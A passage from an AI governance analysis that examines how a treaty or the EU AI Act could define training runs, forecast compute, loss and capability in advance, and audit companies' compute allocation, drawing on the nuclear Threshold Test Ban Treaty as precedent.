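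A ban on models that score above 180 on a fixed capability index would be a rule in this sense, because everyone would know the limit in advance. A ban on "dangerously capable" models would be a standard. The rule is clearer, but a developer still can't tell from it whether a planned run is legal, because that depends on a score nobody has measured yet. Kaplow discusses a similar difficulty for a company that must test its own discharges to learn how the law treats them. If finding out costs too much, people with little to gain may give up legal activities, while people with a lot to gain go ahead and risk the penalty. In AI, those with a lot to gain would include the companies closest to building dangerous models.

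A penalty after training also comes too late to undo the breach. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Training creates many copies across chips and saved checkpoints, and the weights of the top open models take only about a terabyte. Even if the developer deleted the model in front of inspectors, other governments would have to allow for a hidden copy. They would then need to monitor inference, which a treaty limited to training is meant to avoid.

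### What a developer knows before it starts

Developers choose the training method before they start, so they know whether a run will update weights, use backward passes or keep optimizer state. They can also settle many other details in advance. For its open Delphi models, the research community Marin uses a recipe that derives each model's configuration from a compute budget. For one model, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* lists the optimizer, the data mixture, the number of steps (53,131) and a learning rate that rises over the first 10% of the run and falls over the last 20%. An inspector could compare a list like this with the run's records.

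The carry-over test for persistence is a little harder to apply in advance, because whether a later session starts from saved fast weights depends on what the company does after the first session ends. But the company can commit to resetting the weights, and inspectors can check whether it does.

Developers can also plan the total compute. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating it:

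FLOP = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Running 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed would use about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate may be wrong if chips fail or the developer trains for longer. However, the developer can count operations during the run and stop at the limit, so an error in the estimate need not lead to a breach.

### Forecasting the final loss

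Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, so developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. For GPT-4, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is compute, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any results from it. It reported high accuracy and showed the comparison in a graph, but gave no figure for the error.

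Marin registered a forecast of the final loss for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 as much compute as the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. By the Chinchilla formula, an error of that size for a model like Chinchilla is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a little over a tenth.

A 0.2% error would be small enough for many legal purposes, but it comes from one forecast, for a run that followed the same recipe as the smaller ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found such forecasts hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. But in its own experiments, with rigorous tuning, the curves appeared even in models with a few million weights, though extending them still required care. A developer that changes its data or model design may need to fit a new curve.

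### Forecasting capability

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for one group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only if the small models can solve each problem occasionally, so it can't forecast success on problems that only a much larger model can solve. Those may be the problems that matter most for a treaty. On another task, models got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

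Later research found that forecasts of this kind often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on predicting task performance from pretraining loss. A linear trend fit closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

One common problem is that small models score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models help. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the worked solution influences the choice of each token, and a number H sets how strong that influence is. The researchers then fit a single curve to models of different sizes with different amounts of help. Without its upper and lower limits on accuracy, the curve is

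accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is now the base-10 logarithm of training compute, σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI's index also uses, and the three β values come from the fit. Suppose they are 1, 2 and −24. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP then scores 2% without help, 12% when H is 1 and 50% when H is 2. Testing several sizes of model in this way shows how much compute a given amount of help can replace. Setting C to 23 and H to 0 gives a forecast of 27% for an unaided model with 1,000 times the compute.

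In the experiment, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The hinted forecast, based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, was within 3 points of that score, while the ordinary forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case, the ordinary method forecast a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

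Even 4.3 points is a large error for a legal limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a median error of 4.3 points means a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. A developer who wanted at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding a limit of 50% would have to aim for about 37%. With the ordinary method's median error, the safety margin would be about 61 points, which is larger than the limit itself, so no target would be low enough.

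The hinted method also needs a worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve. Most other methods are also hard to apply to new architectures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) observes that these methods usually need either a family of models of different sizes or meaningful scores from many models, and a developer testing a new architecture has neither.

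Post-training adds to the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar amounts of compute varied widely, because post-training often brings out abilities the models already had. A company's own trend can also mislead it. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's estimate that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year on its internal capability index. Claude Opus 4.7 was within about a point of that trend, but Claude Mythos Preview was well above it, which is the jump the article's title refers to.

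| Test | Can a developer apply it before the run? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change, backward pass or optimizer state | Yes | None, unless the plan changes |
| Carry-over between sessions | Yes, if the company commits to resetting the weights | None, if it keeps that commitment |
| Total compute | Approximately | Up to 30% under the EU guidelines, but the developer can stop at the limit |
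| Final loss | By forecast | 0.2% in Marin's forecast |
| Capability | By forecast, often unreliably | Median of 4.3 points with hints and 21 without |

### Advance notice in the European Union

According to Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, developers allocate compute before a large training run, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

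The guidelines therefore tell companies to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking their compute and notify the Commission later if necessary. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, partly because compute is hard to estimate before training ends, but they expect companies to record their assumptions. The Commission can fine a company that fails to notify it, and the company's other duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition.

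Capability forecasts have a more limited role. A company whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model won't match the most advanced ones, and can support this with benchmark results forecast from smaller models. The company must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the company must notify the Commission again. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable forecast, because the duties are triggered by a quantity the company can estimate well, and a doubtful forecast can't delay them.

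The Act's two-week notice period would be far too long for a treaty that banned large runs. The Act requires notice but not permission, so a company can start training on the day it makes its estimate. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed perform about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the EU threshold. The same chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A treaty would need to require approval before the run, as that draft does for runs between its two thresholds.

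### The 150-kiloton limit

Arms control offers a precedent for limiting a quantity that nobody can know exactly in advance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Designers could predict a weapon's yield but learned the true figure only after the explosion. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that models predict will yield 145 kilotons but turns out to be more powerful.

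In an understanding reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations. The United States said it would also review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a deliberate attempt to exceed the limit.

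Even with this allowance, the United States planned tests right up to the limit, and in 1976 Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* confirmed that it would test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons. If errors were equally likely in either direction, half of the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons would have exceeded the limit. Scowcroft also asked for measures to make such breaches less likely, and told the American negotiator not to commit to any permissible size of breach, which would probably have become the new limit.

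Under the treaty, each side was to share geological data and the yields of some tests so that the other could calibrate its seismic instruments. New verification rules, agreed in 1990, based inspectors' rights on a test's planned yield. They allowed on-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons, and a more direct measurement of the explosion for those planned above 50 kilotons.

An AI treaty could copy the use of planned figures. A developer that forecast a strong model would face closer inspection from the start, even if the model later turned out to be weak. Developers could also give inspectors a set of small runs with known results, so that inspectors could check the forecasting method before relying on it.

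The allowance for mistakes is harder to apply to AI. A bomb that exceeds its planned yield is destroyed in the test, but a model that exceeds a capability limit still exists afterwards, and its owner can copy it. Other countries can detect an explosion with seismometers, whereas outsiders need the developer's help to measure a model's loss. However, a developer can stop a training run partway through. This makes an allowance for mistakes largely unnecessary for a limit on compute, and it allows inspectors to enforce limits on loss or capability before the run ends.

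### Declared forecasts and stopping points

A treaty could replace a single test at the end with a series of tests during the run. The developer would first declare its training method, planned compute and stopping points. It would also forecast loss and capability at each stopping point and hand over the results of the small runs it used for the forecasts. At each stopping point, it would save a checkpoint and test it before continuing. If the model was better than forecast by more than an agreed margin, the developer would have to pause, notify the treaty's technical body and wait for permission.

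The treaty can specify before the run when the developer must test and what it must do in response to each result, so the developer would not need to know in advance how capable the final model will be.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.9 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula forecasts a loss of 1.955 halfway through and 1.923 at the end. With a margin of 0.2%, or about 0.004, the run could continue if the halfway loss were 1.952. If it were 1.936, the developer would have to stop, because the model would already have reached the loss forecast for three-quarters of the way through.

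These forecasts would have to account for the learning rate. It usually falls only near the end of a run, so testing a checkpoint from the middle can understate how capable the model could soon become. At each stopping point, the developer could instead copy the model, train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, and test the copy.

Results from the run itself can also improve capability forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of curve. The method needs some results from the run, so it is better suited to a stopping point than to an application to begin training.

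Stopping points would need to be closer together during reinforcement learning, because it can add a lot of capability with little compute. A stopping point every 10²² FLOP would mean ten within the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

A developer might forecast an unrealistically strong model so that the real one never exceeded the forecast. Requiring more inspection from the start for higher forecasts would discourage this. A low forecast would bring less inspection but a greater risk of having to pause. Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when people can learn about their own activity much more cheaply than the government can, as AI companies can. But more detailed reporting rules can lead people to gather information only to decide how best to report.

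Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could make dishonest forecasts harder. With the access described in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators could compare the forecast a company declares with the one its researchers use.

A treaty could also make the forecast a trigger, before anyone measures a result. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company decided in November that it had met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold, so a rule that waited for a model to do so would not yet have applied. But Anthropic was applying its own policy,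 and a company that wanted to avoid new duties could forecast that it would stay below the threshold.

### What remains unsolved

Stopping points can limit the size of a surprise but can't prevent one. By the time a test shows that a checkpoint is dangerous, the model already exists, and inspectors can't verify that the developer has deleted every copy. More frequent tests would catch the problem earlier but would also delay harmless runs.

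Forecasts are least reliable for new methods. A treaty could set a lower compute limit for methods with no record of successful forecasts, but small trial runs may not reveal an ability that appears only in larger models. The published forecast errors described here come mainly from mathematics, programming and exam questions, so they don't show how well a developer could forecast whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon or evade monitoring.

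Nobody has established how large the margin for error should be. A margin of 0.2% on loss might suit Marin's well-tested recipe but stop many runs by honest developers using newer recipes. A wider margin would make it easier for a company to get away with a deliberately low forecast. The United States avoided naming a figure for nuclear tests, but it could discuss each breach with one other government. A technical body supervising many companies would probably need a number, and would have to base it on the errors in far more registered forecasts than developers have published.

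## Can several tests be combined in one rule?

A drafter can count an activity as training if it meets either of two tests, or only if it meets both. The drafter can also let one test create a presumption, so that the activity counts as training unless the company shows otherwise. Each option can correct some of a test's mistakes, but not those that both tests make.

### What joining does to errors

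Suppose companies run 1,000 computing jobs, and 100 of them are the kind a treaty is meant to limit. Test A counts 90% of those 100 as training, but also 5% of the 900 harmless jobs. Test B counts 80% of the 100 and 2% of the 900. The definitions would produce these errors even if inspectors applied them without mistakes.

If the two tests err independently, a rule that requires only one of them misses 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the risky jobs and wrongly counts 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% of the harmless ones. A rule that requires both catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the risky jobs and wrongly counts 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the harmless ones.

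Suppose meeting test A creates a presumption, and companies contest every case. Suppose also that reviewers accept 80% of the challenges that deserve to succeed and 10% of those that don't.

| Rule | Risky jobs caught, out of 100 | Harmless jobs wrongly counted, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 90 | 45 |
| Test B alone | 80 | 18 |
| Either test | 98 | 62 |
| Both tests | 72 | 1 |
| Test A, unless the company rebuts it | 81 | 9 |

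A presumption differs from a rule requiring both tests mainly when the evidence is unclear. If a regulator has to prove both, an inconclusive result on test B means the rule doesn't apply to the company. Under a presumption, the rule applies until the company produces better evidence.

The effects grow with the number of tests. If five independent tests each catch 90% of risky jobs and wrongly count 2% of harmless ones, a rule that requires all five catches 59% of the risky jobs, while a rule that requires at least one wrongly counts 9.6% of the harmless ones.

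Real tests for training are not independent. For example, the backward-pass and optimizer-state tests both miss training by evolution strategies. If test A caught 90 jobs and test B caught only some of those same jobs, a rule that counted a job as training when it met either test would still catch only 90. A drafter gains most by combining tests that fail for different reasons.

Companies will also adapt to the rule. If an activity counts as training only when it both changes weights and stores optimizer state, a company can escape the rule by switching to an optimizer that stores no state. If either is enough, the company has to avoid both, which is much harder. But honest companies have to avoid both too, and a firm that had stopped training would still be in breach because of the optimizer state in its old checkpoints.

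### The European presumption

The European Commission classes a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video, but evidence of what the model can do overrides this result in either direction. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but isn't general-purpose, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

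The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the company can contest this if the threshold wrongly captures its model. The Commission can also designate models that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

To succeed, the company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so an argument that would fail today might succeed for the same model a year later. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. A company can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

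Even if a company wins, the Commission can still designate its model later. A company that wants a designation reversed must wait at least six months and then offer new reasons.

This arrangement puts the work on the company, which already has the test results. But the company wins by showing that its model is weak, and it can easily get low scores on purpose. The compute threshold has also become less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason. If more strong models stay below the threshold as a result, the Commission will have to designate more of them. That is slower, because the Commission has to notice each model and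 build a case, while a company above the threshold has to report itself.

### Size, method and aim in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft combines a limit on size with conditions on method and approval. Leaving aside its lower limit for post-training, a run of C FLOP breaks the rules if

C > 10²⁴, or [C > 10²² and (no approval or an unlisted method)]

A size limit alone would let a developer use a permitted run to try out a far more efficient algorithm. The condition on method prevents this, at least above 10²² FLOP. Smaller experiments fall under the draft's research restrictions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers these restrictions as necessary as the draft's controls on chips.

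The draft also presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would also apply to a developer who exceeded them by honest mistake. For example, a weather-forecasting company might plan a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic and learn afterwards that each one counted as two. The company would need a way to rebut the presumption, such as handing over its code, logs and model.

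### Sorting compute by purpose

Dean and Larsen instead suggest that AI companies log everything their chips do, sort it into capabilities work and other work, and limit the share that goes to capabilities. This approach doesn't depend on a definition of training.

The log would list each job's chip-hours and chip type. For a research job, it would also list the owner, the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would list the account, the model, and whether the company later trains on the result. The company would also keep a transcript unless it had promised the customer not to.

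AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Capabilities work means anything that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are:

- experiments to improve algorithms or data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable models
- running the company's own models to help with any of these.

Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't advance capabilities much with compute it has labelled as other work.

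In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, with 64% going to research and development and 2% to answering customers whose conversations the company later trains on. That second category would cover serving customers while using their ratings to train the model. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable system.

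A cap of this kind can be combined with other restrictions. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare it with a deployment lag, a rule that AI research may use only models at least some number of months old. They rate the cap as similar or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag slows it more in the long term. With both in place, a company would break the agreement by violating either one.

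### The audit and its error

The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of its other projects, for example 30 of them, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute labelled as other work went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

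*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two tasks. Auditors have to check that the computing they can see matches the company's claims, and that the company has no other computing.

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. The system is a proposal, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

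A 6% error could mean 6% of the reported figure or six percentage points of all the company's compute. If a company reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities, the true share could be 15.9% in the first case and 21% in the second. Either would still be a large reduction from 66%. But for a company with a million H100s, six percentage points is 60,000 chips, which at 40% of peak speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours. An audit with that error might be accurate enough for slowing a company down, but it could not enforce a ban on large runs.

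### Is purpose easier to misstate?

A company can more easily misstate why it ran a job than what the job did to a model. Repeating a sample of training steps can show whether the weights changed as declared, but not why the company ran them. The code may not show the purpose either, because training a model to invent fewer facts or to program better may use the same code with different data.

Staff may also misclassify work without lying. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could optimize for the reported number by describing capabilities projects in more favourable terms or by doing the work on someone else's computers.

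Their definition offers some protection because it doesn't excuse work that improves capabilities, even if the people doing it sincerely care about safety. Westover and Sheffield, who propose a more detailed classification, want it to slow progress even if companies reframe their work to avoid it. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would achieve this, but they prefer to exempt some activities so that companies can improve safety and the public can use the models. If the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping them. The rule would then come closer to separating serving customers from everything else, which is easier for an auditor to check.

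A rule about mechanism also needs an audit. Lifland argues that to enforce a requirement for approval before training runs, inspectors must be sure they have found all the computing. Hidden chips would defeat both kinds of rule, but a purpose rule is also vulnerable to mislabelling.

A purpose rule has the advantage of covering research that a rule about training does not. Lifland shares Stein-Perlman's worry that unused training methods would accumulate while a treaty only delayed training runs. A cap on capabilities work would slow only some of that research. Westover and Sheffield treat jobs that use little compute as negligible, but Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Proving that an idea works at scale takes far more compute, so a cap would probably slow the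 testing of ideas more than it would stop people from having them.

The objection is therefore much stronger against defining a ban by purpose. A company that mislabels a few percent of its compute under a cap progresses slightly faster than it should, but under a ban that few percent could be the forbidden run.

Other evidence can make mislabelling riskier. Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes automated review of a company's code, resident auditors, signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, and tests for capability gains that the company can't explain. If a company reported little capabilities work but its next model was much stronger, auditors would have a reason to investigate. They could use a capability test this way to check the company's declared purpose, without a legal limit on the score. Anthropic has begun publishing figures on how it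 allocates its compute, which its embedded evaluators are meant to monitor.

### Seven cases

The table shows the result of each test for seven activities, assuming that inspectors measure loss without a special prompt but measure capability with one if the user has it. The test-time training ends with a reset after each document. The last column uses Dean and Larsen's definition.

| Activity | Weights optimized? | Backward pass? | Optimizer state? | Carries over to later sessions? | Loss falls? | Capability rises? | Capabilities work? |
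|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RL post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with an evolution strategy | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution study | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Very long prompt | No | No | No | No | No | Often | Depends on the user |
| Test-time training with a reset | Probably | Usually | Sometimes | No | Until the reset | Sometimes | Not when serving customers |
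| Generating synthetic data | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If meeting any one test were enough, all seven activities could count as training, but only the pretraining run would count if a rule required every test. The result of a majority rule would depend on which tests the drafter included. For example, fine-tuning with an evolution strategy meets four of the seven tests, but it would meet only four of eight, and lose its majority, if the drafter added a separate test for stored gradients.

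RL post-training passes every test except loss reduction, so a rule meant to cover it can include a fall in loss as one of several alternative tests but can't require one.

The backward-pass and optimizer-state tests both miss the evolution strategy, so a rule that joins them with "or" misses it too. Adding weight changes as a third alternative would include the evolution strategy, but the first two tests would then add almost nothing except unwanted cases, such as the attribution study.

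The attribution study is also a hard case for a purpose rule. The same calculation may count as other work if researchers use it to look for deception in a finished model, but it is capabilities work if they use it to choose data for the next training run. The weight-change rule treats both uses as inference and leaves any restriction to the rules on research.

A capability test may count a long prompt as training. Under a purpose rule, the computing for that prompt is ordinary service if a customer writes it, but capabilities work if one of the company's own researchers uses it to get help designing a training algorithm. This distinction is reasonable for a cap on research, but it would be odd for a definition of training to depend on who wrote the prompt.

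Test-time training is where combining tests helps most, because the weight-change rule alone would probably count ordinary use of some recent models. Adding the carry-over test and the limit on computation within a session gives a single rule:

training = weights optimized and (result carries over or session exceeds 10²² FLOP)

Synthetic data needs a different kind of combination, because every test except purpose treats generating it as inference. A treaty can use one test to decide whether a training run took place and another to decide how large it was. In the earlier example, the company used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data and 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on it. The weight-change rule would identify this as a training run. Under the MIRI draft, the company could seek approval if the treaty counted only the training compute. Counting the compute used to generate the data as well would make the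 run about twice the size at which the draft bans training.
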